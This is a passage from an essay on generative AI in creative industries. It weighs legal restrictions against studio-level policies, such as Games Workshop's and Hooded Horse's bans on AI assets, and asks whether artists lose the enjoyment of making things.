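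Restricting AI could also prevent works that take no commissions from artists, because nobody would have paid an artist to make them. In *生成 AI による創作で「文化」が変わる* (2026), Fujita of the Tokyo Foundation, a research institute, argues that AI makes it easy to turn a memory, a fantasy or a life one did not choose into a song, a comic or a film. Such a work may matter only to its maker and a handful of others, but its maker may have enjoyed creating it. The people in Wang and colleagues' experiments became absorbed in prompting. A law that forbade their pleasure to protect Kojima's would be hard to defend.

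Ryo Shimanami, a law professor at Kobe University who works on the question for the government, told Kansai TV that something is wrong with a legal system if the people who sustain the creative industries can no longer make a living. He also warned that overly strong rights could kill a useful technology. Both points are fair, but they concern income and access, and even a perfect compromise between them would not give a painter back the time she used to spend painting.

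### What studios decide for themselves

A law can't easily protect the enjoyment of making things, because the same task is a pleasure for one person and a chore for another. But a studio could let one artist use AI to make her textures while another keeps painting them, and change the arrangement the next year if either was unhappy.

Some companies restrict AI in their own production. In January 2026 Kevin Rountree, chief executive of Games Workshop, the British company behind *Warhammer*, told investors that it does not allow AI in its design processes and was hiring more artists, writers and sculptors. This goes further than Steam's rule or the EU's, because it covers sketches that customers never see. It is probably good business too, as customers assemble and paint the company's plastic figures themselves. Hooded Horse, which publishes strategy games, bans AI assets in its contracts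 and discourages developers from using them even as placeholders.

Players help to enforce such choices by getting angry. Their anger led Larian to give up AI concept art within weeks, and some players were also angry with Kojima over the Prada film. But players can only object to what they find out about, and they tend to object to AI in general. They probably don't know whether the artist who lost a task liked doing it.

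A company can also reverse its policy more easily than a country can repeal a law, and it will come under pressure to do so if a rival makes games of the same quality for half the money. Kojima runs an independent studio, so he can keep as much of the work for people as his budget allows. A background painter at a company with outside shareholders has no say in this unless she and her colleagues win a clause like the one the screenwriters got.
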